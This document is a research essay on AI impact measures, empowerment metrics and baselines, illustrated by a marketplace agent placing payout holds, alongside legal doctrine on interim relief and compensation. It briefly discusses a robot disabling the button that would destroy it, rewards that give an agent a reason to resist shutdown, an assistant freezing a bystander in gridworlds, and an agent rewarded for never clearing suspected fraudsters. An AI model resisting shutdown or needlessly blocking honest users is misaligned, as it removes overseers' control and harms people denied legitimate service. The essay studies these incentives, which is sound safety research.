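*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same limitation. In one of its examples, which is close to a hold, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it around for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The tool goes back undamaged, but other workers have had to wait. The paper's remedy adds to the agent's reward, at each step, a weighted estimate of the rewards that others receive at that step. If the agent gives full weight to the seller's income, a ten-day hold lowers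 its reward by 2,000 dollars, exactly the interim loss.

This method requires the agent to guess what other people want, and it needs a weight for each person. The guess is easy for a seller's income but harder for the other things a suspension can take away, such as reputation.

### Counting what people can do

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid the guess. Building on their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they count how many goals a person could reach, whichever of them the person actually has. A person's capability for a goal *g*, written C(g), is 1 if the world already meets the goal. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount. With a discount of 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in *n* steps has a capability of 0.99^n. The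 person's power is then

I = log₂ of the sum over all possible goals *g* of C(g)^ζ

and the unit is bits. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. This makes reliable options count for more than gambles. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a capability of one half give 0 bits.

Suppose the seller has four possible goals: buying stock, shipping orders, launching a product and closing the shop. Without a hold, the seller can reach any of them with certainty and almost immediately, so power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A 30-day hold blocks the first three, but the seller can still close the shop. On the first day of the hold, the three blocked goals each have a capability of 0.99^30, or about 0.74. Squaring gives 0.547, so power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.547), or about 1.40 bits. If the marketplace blocks the three goals permanently, only one remains,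 and power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The measure thus distinguishes between a short hold, a long hold and closure. It also accounts for deadlines if the model includes them. If the product is for a holiday within the 30 days, the hold blocks that goal permanently, and power drops to about 1.07 bits.

The table compares the measures for an honest seller. It assumes that the agent could lift the hold within a day if it chose to, and that the unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties each apply once per hold. The measures use different units, so the rows show only how each one changes with a longer hold.

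| Measure | What it looks at | 1-day hold | 10-day hold | 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, no discount | Payouts on or off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachability, discount 0.99 | Payouts on or off | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.99 | Payouts on or off | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Attainable utility, discount 0.99 | Income the agent could secure for the seller | $200 | $200 | $200 |
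| Unreachability, no discount | Days traded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, no discount | Days traded | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Others' rewards, full weight | Seller's actual income | $200 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Human power lost on the first day | Seller's four goals | 0.02 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.60 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's agent also considers people's power at every later moment. For one person, with the remaining parameters set to 1, each day adds 2^(−I) to a total that the agent tries to keep low. A day at 2 bits adds 0.25, the first day of a 30-day hold adds about 0.38, and a day at 0 bits adds 1. If the agent weights all days equally, a ten-day hold raises the total by more than fifty times as much as a one-day hold, because it lasts more days and the seller's goals are further away on most of them. That seems roughly right for a small business, which can usually survive one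 bad day but may not survive ten in a row.

The buyers' power counts as well as the seller's. If the seller turns out to be a fraud, the agent has to compare the seller's options with the buyers', and Heitzig and Potham designed their formula to favour whoever has the least power. At one setting, if one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain to three others who started with 1 bit each can make up for it. A fraud with many victims could still justify a hold. But the formula gives a fraudster's goals no less weight than anyone else's, so the case for the hold must rest entirely on what it protects for buyers.

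An agent that prefers temporary losses to permanent ones may resist being destroyed when it applies that preference to itself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot that people rely on usually leaves its pause button working, since they would lose its help only for a while. For most settings, it disables the button that would destroy it because they would lose its help permanently, even though an overseer may well want both buttons to work.

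So far the measure is a theory, supported by proofs about small invented situations. Heitzig and Potham plan further work on estimating power in larger situations. The agent also needs a good model of how people behave. If the model were too optimistic and assumed that sellers easily find another marketplace, the agent would underestimate the harm that holds do.

### Freezing a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* how an agent can come to restrict someone it was never told to harm. They built five-by-five gridworlds, each with a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. They measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its actions influence the state of the world three steps later. An assistant disempowers the bystander if this influence, added up over a run, is lower than it would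 be with an assistant that acts at random.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained assistants either to infer the user's goal and help with it or to increase the user's empowerment. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the abilities and the objective.

Both extremes come from the condition most like a payout hold, in which the assistant could move any box in the grid and also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, after which the freeze wore off completely. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 58% when they could move boxes but not freeze anyone. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Assistants that increased the user's empowerment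 disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, compared with 31% when they could not freeze it. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, while the empowerment-increasing assistant already expects the bystander to move at random and so gains less from freezing it.

These are toy worlds, and the percentages show how often the bystander lost influence but not how much. The baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes freeze the bystander too, so the rates might be higher against an assistant that did nothing. Still, the result fits the marketplace uncomfortably well. An agent whose only task is to protect buyers is in the position of the goal-inferring assistant, and an honest seller is a bystander whose activity sometimes looks like fraud.

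Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures would miss some of this harm, because a state can remain reachable while the bystander loses all influence over whether it comes about. As a remedy, they tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user did significantly worse, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment. A marketplace that counted sellers' options would similarly have to accept somewhat more fraud and decide how much.

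### Can a measure be neutral about values?

Impact measures were appealing partly because they might work without anyone having to specify human values. Stuart Armstrong used his bucket of water example to argue that they can't, and Krakovna largely agrees. In the AXRP interview, she said it is "probably not possible" to build a measure that is both useful and neutral about values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. But she didn't think neutrality was very important.

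In her view, human preferences can enter a measure through its description of the world and through the weights it puts on different states or future tasks. The description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. For example, it can ignore the positions of the molecules in a vase but may need to record the vase's colour. She had suggested a similar use of weights in her reply to Armstrong.

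The two descriptions of the seller's account differ in this way. One records days of trading and the other records only whether payouts are on, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the first. Under Krakovna's test, the days belong in the description because the seller plainly cares about them. A marketplace that considered only its own preferences might leave them out, so the test must also specify whose preferences count.

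If designers have to include human preferences anyway, they could arguably skip the impact measure and teach the agent human values directly. Krakovna was unsure about this, but thought a separate impact penalty might make an agent's reward easier for people to interpret. For the seller's hold, a more practical advantage of the separate penalty is that it needs very little information about values. Someone has to decide that sellers' lost trading counts and roughly how much, which is much less work than describing everything sellers want.

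Heitzig and Potham come closest to neutrality, since their agent makes no assumption about which goals a person really has. Designers still have to list the possible goals, and the list affects the result. Suppose they merge buying stock, shipping orders and launching a product into a single goal called "trading". The seller then has two goals and 1 bit of power, which drops to about 0.63 bits on the first day of a 30-day hold. The measured loss falls from 0.60 bits to 0.37, although the hold affects the seller in exactly the same way. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and of the model's level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking". On a marketplace, the people making those choices would work for the company that places the holds.

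## What counts as doing nothing

The marketplace's designers also have to choose the baseline, which is usually a world where the agent does nothing. Once the agent has placed a hold, though, "doing nothing" can mean leaving the hold in place or never having placed it. The first baseline gives the agent a reason to keep the hold, while the second gives a reason to lift it.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. This works if only the agent changes anything. To show what goes wrong otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it, while the agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off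 the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With this baseline, penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the customer's food.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving the dish alone. The baseline causes a problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every later step because the vase is intact. The agent can stop the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier effects in this way is called offsetting.

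Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt and not again afterwards, so it has no reason to put the vase back. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next comparison. By the time it lands, the baseline also includes a broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. Designers therefore add a look-ahead, which simulates both worlds forward with the agent idle and compares the results.

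*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the assumption behind each choice of baseline. Designers who choose the starting state assume that the world was already well arranged. Those who choose the inaction baseline assume that the processes already under way would have led to a good result. Those who choose the stepwise baseline assume that people and other processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. This last assumption is doubtful for a seller under a hold, who can do little to readjust.

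### A hold already in place

Suppose payouts were enabled when the marketplace activated the agent, and the agent placed a hold yesterday. With a discount of 0.99, the unreachability penalty for placing the hold was 0.01.

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that leaves the hold in place is compared with one that does the same, so it incurs no penalty. A better deviation measure doesn't change this, even one that records every lost day of trading. Lifting the hold is an action, and it incurs a penalty of 0.01, the same as placing it did. If the designers use attainable utility and the seller's income instead, the penalty is 200 dollars for placing the hold and another 200 for lifting it, because that measure penalises gains as well as losses. These penalties are small, but an agent whose only task is to reduce fraud gets no reward for releasing an honest seller, so a small penalty is enough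 to stop it from doing so.

Under the inaction baseline, payouts are still on in the comparison world, so the agent incurs the 0.01 penalty again every day until it lifts the hold. This incentive to lift the hold depends on the discount. Without one, a hold that the agent can lift incurs no penalty, so the agent has none to avoid by lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same thing in the vase test, where undiscounted relative reachability did not lead the agent to put the vase back, because removing it had incurred no penalty.

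The starting-state baseline also gives the agent a reason to lift its own hold, but the same reason applies to holds that staff have placed. The table shows the penalties for both kinds of hold.

| Baseline | Keeping the agent's own hold | Lifting it | Keeping a hold that staff placed later | Lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.01 a day | 0 | 0.01 a day | 0 |
| Inaction | 0.01 a day | 0 | 0 | 0.01 a day |
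| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.01 once | 0 | 0.01 once |

The inaction baseline gives the most sensible row, because the agent has a reason to undo its own actions but none to overrule anyone else. However, the result depends on when the agent started. Suppose the marketplace replaces the agent with a new version on the fifth day of a hold, and the new version's baseline begins on the day it is switched on. That baseline already includes the hold, so the new version has no more reason to lift it than if staff had placed it.

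### When undoing is what people want

Researchers first treated offsetting as a fault. It would be one if the seller were fraudulent and the agent, having earned its reward by stopping the fraud, then lifted the hold to reduce its penalty, like the agent that puts the vase back on the belt. But if the seller is honest, the marketplace should want the agent to lift the hold.

In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues argued that some offsetting is desirable. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Under the stepwise baseline with a look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to prevent it.

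The same thing can happen with a hold. Suppose the measure records lost days of trading, and the look-ahead correctly predicts that staff will lift the hold after ten days. The agent receives the penalty for all ten days when it places the hold. At the end of the second day, the seller sends invoices that clear everything up. Lifting the hold now would save the seller eight days of trading and 1,600 dollars, but it would not reduce the agent's penalty.

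Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish good offsetting from bad. An agent should be free to undo things it did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but it should not undo the consequences of completing the task, such as the vase being safe. By this test a hold is a means, because the marketplace wants to stop fraud and has no interest in leaving a seller unpaid. But if the seller is a fraudster, lifting the hold also undoes the consequence the marketplace wanted. Designers can use the test to work out what they want from the agent, but the agent still has to find out whether there was any fraud to stop.

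Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. The agent would earn a reward for every moment the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. A marketplace could similarly reward its agent for each day that a fraudster can't sell, so the agent would stop earning the reward if it lifted the hold.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying where it is. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after its work is done has a reason to resist being shut down. The first objection worries me most for holds, because an agent rewarded for each day a suspected fraudster was blocked would get the most reward by never clearing anyone. The marketplace would have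 to reward the agent only for fraud that staff had confirmed, which takes them ten days.

### Has anyone solved the baseline problem?

Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem" and that the field needed a new baseline. They suggested drawing a causal graph of the task, protecting whatever follows from reaching the goal, and letting the agent undo everything else. This would work only for tasks with a definite goal state, and they left the general case open.

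Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent evaluates a whole plan over a fixed window and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. With a ten-day window, the agent would compare placing a hold, investigating and lifting the hold with leaving the seller alone, and a plan that lifts the hold earlier would get a lower penalty. But after ten days a new window opens with the hold already in place, and keeping it once again incurs no penalty. Naiff and Goel think incentives to offset are fairly harmless over short periods but risky over long ones, because other people may have made decisions that rely on the change. If a hold has lasted a year, the marketplace may have used the seller's withheld money to refund buyers, and releasing the payouts would mean paying the same money twice.

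Later papers have mostly kept the older baselines or changed what they are for. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it ensures that not acting carries no penalty, but that same property lets a hold continue. Nayebi uses doing nothing only as a point of comparison inside the penalty. The agent itself can only act, wait for a person, or switch off. This avoids treating the baseline as a safe option, but the agent still needs a baseline. I don't know of one that reliably leads an agent to lift a mistaken hold and keep a justified one.

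### When doing nothing is unsafe

The baselines also share a problem unrelated to offsetting. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. Using a baseline where the agent does nothing from the start doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

When the default is dangerous, an agent can also escape a penalty for smaller harms. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the car is on a winding road, so at every moment the stepwise comparison world contains a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a held seller's open orders will lapse because there is no money to ship them, an agent is not penalized for cancelling them.

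Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, and need not be safe. They argue that a bad default isn't a side effect of the agent's actions, because the agent didn't cause it. This is a good answer when the default is a customer eating sushi, but a poor one under the stepwise baseline when the default is a seller going unpaid because of the agent's own hold.

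On the marketplace, both versions of doing nothing can do harm. Buyers keep losing money if the agent leaves a fraudulent seller alone, and an honest seller keeps losing income if the agent leaves the hold in place.

### A baseline that is itself a hold

Some designers replace inaction with a cautious default. In Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the baseline is an action such as deferring or doing nothing, and they assume it causes no loss. The method penalizes the agent for departing from this baseline, and the penalty's weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after harmless ones.

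They tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The table gives the results for a target violation rate of 10%.

| Agent | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Game reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Game reward |
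|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

The method came close to its target and kept much of the reward, but the zeros in the last row are true by definition. Overman and Bayati count only violations beyond the minimum that any available action would involve, so if every option hurts someone, the least harmful one counts as harmless. That is a fair way to judge a player who has no good options, but it leaves out the harm the victim still suffers.

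Suppose a marketplace uses this method and decides that the cautious default is to withhold payouts until staff have reviewed them. It would then record each wrongful hold as harmless and each missed fraud as a loss, which pushes the agent towards more holds. The marketplace could meet its target for recorded losses while honest sellers went out of business. If it also recorded the sellers' losses, the default would no longer be free of loss, and Overman and Bayati's proof, which relies on a harmless fallback action, would no longer apply.

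In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a contract fixes a safe default for each action in advance, so that the operator can't pick a convenient one after seeing the price. The default is the version of the action that commits the agent to least in the outside world. For "pay invoice", it is a draft payment awaiting approval. The draft is usually harmless to the payer, but the person who sent the invoice has to wait for the money.

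Handing the decision to people doesn't settle what counts as doing nothing either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal that the baseline be the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. On the marketplace, the humans need ten days to decide, and payouts are either on or off in the meantime, so somebody has to choose a default before the delegation begins.

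### The status quo in court

Judges have their own baseline, the status quo. They often say that interim relief, a temporary court order protecting a party until the case is decided, exists to preserve it. In a leading American case, the Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a religious group sought protection from federal drug law for its sacramental tea. The appeals court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction that would alter the status quo must make a stronger case than usual. The group met that standard and kept its injunction.

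Much depends on what the status quo is, and the Tenth Circuit has described it in two ways. In a 1991 dispute involving Visa, it defined the status quo by "the reality of the existing status and relationships between the parties", whatever their legal rights. *Defs. Resp. to Motion for PI* (2024), a brief for defendants resisting an injunction, relies on that passage. In a later opinion, the court asked whether an injunction would change the last peaceable, uncontested status between the parties.

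Suppose that on the third day of the hold, the seller asks a court to order the payouts released. If the status quo is the present situation, the order would change it, because payouts are currently stopped, and the seller faces the heavier burden. If the status quo is the last uncontested situation, the order would restore it, because payouts were being made until the marketplace stopped them. The first reading works like the stepwise baseline, because whoever acts first sets the status quo. The second is closer to the inaction baseline.

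An interim order can become the status quo that people want to preserve. In a case before the Tenth Circuit (2001), a tribe had won an injunction, and the defendants complained that it changed the status quo instead of preserving it. The trial judge had refused to suspend the injunction because the tribe's members would "immediately become vulnerable" to arrests and citations. By then the injunction was protecting them, so suspending it would have been disruptive.

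The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, criticised the focus on the status quo in *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974). It said that if the existing situation is itself causing irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not adequately make good, a court should change the situation. On this view, preventing the harm matters much more than leaving things as they are. I find this persuasive for holds, because an honest seller's losses are the same whether a lawyer calls the hold a change or the status quo.

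### Whether a challenge suspends the decision

When a public authority makes a decision against someone, lawmakers can settle in advance what happens by default while a challenge is pending, so that nobody has to argue about the status quo. The main choice is whether the challenge has suspensive effect, meaning that it stops the decision from operating in the meantime.

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or court action against a burdensome decision generally prevents the authority from carrying it out, according to MTR Legal's *Suspension of (Immediate) Enforcement*. MTR Legal describes the purpose as protecting people from the provisional disadvantages of state action, which are very close to the interim loss. A German doctor who challenges the suspension of her licence can in principle go on practising until the challenge is decided.

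The suspensive effect has large exceptions. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO)* explains that either a statute or an administrative order can remove it. Section 80 itself exempts demands for taxes and public fees, and urgent police orders. Asylum law reverses the general rule, and under *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, a court action suspends a decision only in listed cases. An authority can also order immediate enforcement of a particular decision if the public interest requires it, but must normally give written reasons. The medical board will probably do this if it thinks the doctor is a danger to patients, and she can then ask the court to restore the suspensive effect.

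EU and US law have the opposite default. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bringing a case before the Court of Justice does not suspend the challenged act, although the Court can order a suspension. In the United States, a federal agency's decision normally stays in force during a court challenge unless the agency postpones it, a court stays it, or a statute provides otherwise. The person affected has to ask for the stay and persuade the court or agency to grant it.

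Each rule determines who loses money during the review. Suppose the seller challenges the hold on the first day and the review takes ten days. If the hold stays in place during the review, an honest seller loses 2,000 dollars, but a fraudulent one can't reach buyers. If the challenge suspends the hold, an honest seller loses almost nothing, but a fraudulent one takes 6,000 dollars from buyers. Fraudsters will then learn to challenge holds immediately.

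The rules also determine who has to act. Under the German rule, an authority that wants its decision to take effect at once usually has to explain why the case can't wait. Under the EU and US rules, the person affected has to go to court, and a seller with no income would struggle to pay a lawyer. A marketplace could follow the German rule by letting a challenge lift the hold unless staff give reasons for keeping it on that particular seller. This would protect buyers from an obvious fraudster without making the hold the default for everyone who objects. It wouldn't help a seller who didn't know how to object, so the agent's own baseline would still matter in that case.

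## When later compensation can make up for the loss

Whichever default lawmakers choose, someone bears a loss while a challenge is pending. Before shifting that loss to the other side, a judge will usually want to know whether money could compensate for it later. If so, the person bearing the loss can wait for the judgment and collect then. Otherwise the harm is irreparable, and the case for intervening immediately is much stronger.

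A marketplace could similarly reason that a ten-day hold on an honest seller's 2,000 dollars does no lasting harm if the seller eventually gets the money back. That reasoning is sound only if someone pays the seller while the money is still useful.

### What courts treat as irreparable

In 1971 Jeanne Murray's managers at the US General Services Administration told her they were dismissing her after about four months in the job. She was on probation, so they owed her little explanation. But an internal memo also discussed her conduct in an earlier job, and if that was part of the reason, regulations entitled her to a detailed notice and a chance to reply. She appealed to the Civil Service Commission, which had no power to keep her in her job in the meantime, so she asked a federal court to keep her there. The court agreed without hearing any witnesses on what she would lose if dismissed.

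In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this was a mistake. They reasoned that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable if the person will eventually recover it, and the Back Pay Act promised full pay to employees whom the government had wrongly dismissed. Having few savings or trouble finding another job would not make the loss irreparable, however badly it hurt a particular person, because most dismissed employees face those difficulties. They also reasoned that a ruling that the agency had broken its own procedures would repair any damage to Murray's reputation. The majority left room for extraordinary cases, which they thought hard to define in advance.

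Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that dismissed federal employees often waited several years for their back pay. By then they might have lost their homes and turned to public assistance, and Marshall thought this harm was irreparable even if it was common. William Douglas, also dissenting, worried more about stigma. Accusations were going into data banks that a computer could search instantly, and he doubted that news of someone's innocence would ever reach everyone who had seen the accusations.

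The majority's argument relies heavily on the Back Pay Act, and no such statute covers a marketplace seller. Even on the majority's view, the seller can recover the 2,000 dollars only if the marketplace has promised to repay it or a court can order repayment. The majority also had special reasons for staying out of Murray's dispute, including the government's traditional freedom to manage its own staff, and it required unusually serious harm to outweigh those reasons.

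Proving irreparable harm doesn't guarantee an injunction. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California, arguing that the Navy should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. Using the Navy's figures, the appeals court expected the training to cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. It had held that plaintiffs with a strong claim need to show only a possibility of irreparable harm.

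The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely. But it lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged because it found that the need to train crews to find enemy submarines outweighed the harm, even if that harm was likely. A seller who proved that a hold would ruin their business could also lose if the danger to buyers was great enough.

EU courts also normally treat financial loss as reparable. In a case brought in 2025, the EU General Court refused interim measures and repeated that a financial loss is not urgent if the applicant can obtain compensation for it later. The courts make an exception when the loss threatens to put a firm out of business before the final judgment, because damages would then come too late to help it.

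A loss that grows every day may still not be urgent. Mondaq's *LD Milan, June 17, 2026, order on provisional measures* describes a ruling of the Unified Patent Court, a court shared by a group of EU countries. Under the ruling, a patent owner who is already suing cannot show urgency just by pointing to mounting losses, because losses normally grow during a case. The owner must show that something new has made the situation worse. For a seller losing 200 dollars a day, the new development might be a bank calling in a loan.

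### The price of an interim order

English courts normally require anyone who wants an interim injunction to give an undertaking in damages, which the judge in *Watson's Dairies v A G Lambert & Partners & Ors* called "the price of any injunction". The undertaking is a promise to compensate the other side if the trial shows that the injunction was unjustified.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975). Cyanamid had a patent on a synthetic surgical stitch that dissolves in the body, and held about 15% of the British market for absorbable stitches. Ethicon supplied 80% of that market and was planning to sell its own synthetic stitch. Cyanamid asked for an injunction to keep Ethicon's new stitch off the market until the trial, which might be two or three years away.

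Lord Diplock, whose opinion the other judges adopted, said that courts should not try to settle such a case early on written evidence that nobody had cross-examined. Once there is a serious question to try, the judge should turn to money:

1. Suppose the claimant wins at trial. If damages would make up for the wait, and the defendant could pay them, the judge should normally refuse the injunction, however strong the claim looks.
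2. If damages would not be enough, suppose instead that the defendant wins. If the claimant's undertaking would cover what the defendant lost under the injunction, and the claimant could pay, the defendant's losses are no reason to refuse it.
3. If either remedy is in doubt, the judge weighs the harm to each side, which lawyers call the balance of convenience.

Cyanamid got its injunction. Ethicon wasn't yet selling the new stitch, so the injunction would close no factories. But without it, Cyanamid would have lost its chance to build up the market. Once doctors were used to Ethicon's stitch, Cyanamid might have found it commercially impossible to take the stitch away from them, even after winning in court. Diplock added that interrupting an established business does more harm than delaying a new one, because the owner has to build it up again. That counts against putting a hold on a seller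 who is already trading.

English judges still ask these questions, and 8 New Square's *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance* sets out a version from a 2025 Court of Appeal decision. Companies also use undertakings to agree a short delay before a judge rules. According to *AstraZeneca v Glenmark*, AstraZeneca applied for an injunction on 6 March 2025, and in return for an undertaking, Glenmark delayed a product launch until the hearing three weeks later.

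Suppose the marketplace had to answer Diplock's questions before each hold. It would probably find that a fraudulent seller left alone for ten days couldn't repay the buyers' 6,000 dollars afterwards, because the money would be gone. A large marketplace could easily repay an honest seller's 2,000 dollars. If it has promised to do so, the honest seller's loss is a fairly weak objection to the hold. If it hasn't, it gets the benefit of an injunction without the obligation to compensate that normally comes with one.

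Public authorities often don't pay for such losses either. In US federal courts, a private party who obtains a preliminary injunction normally has to put up security for the other side's losses, but the federal government does not. The political philosopher Robert Goodin observes in *Theories of compensation* (2010) that nobody thinks health officials may quarantine a smallpox patient only if they pay the patient's lost wages, or that they owe money to the owner of an unsanitary restaurant they close. People in quarantine or prison usually receive a small daily sum, but those who successfully sue for false imprisonment get far more.

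An authority that had to pay compensation for every precaution might hesitate to protect the public. A marketplace also protects the public, but it has a weaker claim to be excused from paying because it earns commission on the trade it protects.

Platforms usually limit their liability by contract. In the English case of *AB v CD*, one party moved in 2013 to end a licence for an online marketplace. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Are limited damages adequate?*, the contract ruled out claims for lost profits and limited damages to certain sums from the six months before the breach. Under terms like these, a seller might recover nothing for ten days of lost trading.

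Such terms can count against the company that relies on them. Fenwick Elliott's *Injunctions, limitation of liability clauses and the meaning of “adequate remedy”* describes a Court of Appeal ruling that, when a claimant seeks an interim injunction, damages may be inadequate if the contract prevents the claimant from recovering the real loss. By this reasoning, a marketplace whose terms exclude compensation for lost trading gives the seller a better argument for releasing the payouts straight away.

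### What money can replace

Whether damages are adequate also depends on what the person can do with the money. Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as when someone who has lost a leg is given an artificial one. Ends-displacing compensation leaves people as well off as before but with different ends, as when a widow is given a Mediterranean cruise.

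Many economists would see no important difference if the person is equally satisfied either way. Goodin thinks there is one, because nobody asked the person. He imagines someone selling his house without his permission and then telling him it fetched an excellent price. He might have agreed to that price, but the decision was his to make.

Goodin concludes that people should receive ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is available, but that such compensation cannot justify inflicting the loss. It may be right to pay a soldier's widow 100,000 pounds, but that doesn't make it right to use that figure when deciding whether to buy flak jackets.

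Money compensates best when people can use it to buy a replacement for what they lost. A seller who receives $2,000 can buy stock and carry on, so the payment replaces means. But if the seller needed the stock for the holidays and the payment arrives in January, the delay makes the same sum ends-displacing, because the seller has to spend it on some other plan.

Sunstein distinguishes irreversible losses that take away options people would have paid to keep open from those that destroy something with no equivalent, such as a species. Even a generous payment can't fully make up for the second kind, because money is a different kind of good. This doesn't make a species infinitely valuable, and people regularly trade such things against money. Sunstein also warns that every option in a decision may involve irreversible losses. For example, a country that burns less coal to slow climate change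 may come to depend more on nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own.

An early payment may keep options open for someone under a hold, but it won't restore anything irreplaceable that the hold destroys.

### A seller, a patient and a candidate

Even when a seller loses only money, later compensation may come too late to save the business. Suppose a marketplace puts a seller on hold during a 30-day review, and the seller's savings run out after 20 days. On day 20 the seller goes bankrupt, having lost 4,000 dollars. On day 30 staff clear the seller, and the marketplace pays 6,000 dollars, 200 for each day of the hold. By then the customers have gone elsewhere, and creditors may take the payment. Paying 200 dollars a day during the hold would have cost the marketplace the same amount, and the business might have survived.

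The EU courts would probably accept this harm as irreparable if the seller could prove the danger in time. American courts also tend to do so for a business facing bankruptcy, but a dismissed government employee who had also run out of savings would face the contrary precedent of *Sampson*.

Paying early is risky for the marketplace because it doesn't yet know whether the seller is honest. The European Commission had a similar worry in *European Commission v ANKO AE Antiprosopeion, Emporiou kai Viomichanias* (2014), a European Court of Justice case. It had suspended payments to a company for two research projects after audits of other projects found irregularities. When a court ordered it to pay, it asked to have the order suspended, and one of the issues was the company's manifest insolvency. Someone who pays an insolvent company may never get the money back, even after winning the case.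 So a seller's lack of money makes early payment dangerous for the marketplace, even though it also makes waiting dangerous for the seller.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent suspends approval for an operation because the claim looks false, and staff take 30 days to clear it. If the operation works just as well a month later, the insurer can repay any lost wages, but the patient has still had a month of pain. If the delay has left the patient disabled, the insurer can pay for a carer but can't restore the patient's health. Payments for such losses can be small. In one study of out-of-court settlements that Goodin cites, the average payment for pain and similar losses was 973 pounds, though nearly 40% of the cases involved permanent disability.

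Even a much larger payment might not make up for the loss, as Goodin shows with an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman is willing to pay 5,000 dollars to reduce her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This implies that a healthy breast is worth 100,000 dollars to her (5,000 divided by 0.05). Yet she may sensibly insure only for the medical bills, because the insurance money would not give her the breast back. An insurer that measured the harm of delay by what patients would accept or claim afterwards could therefore badly underestimate how much avoiding that harm was worth to them.

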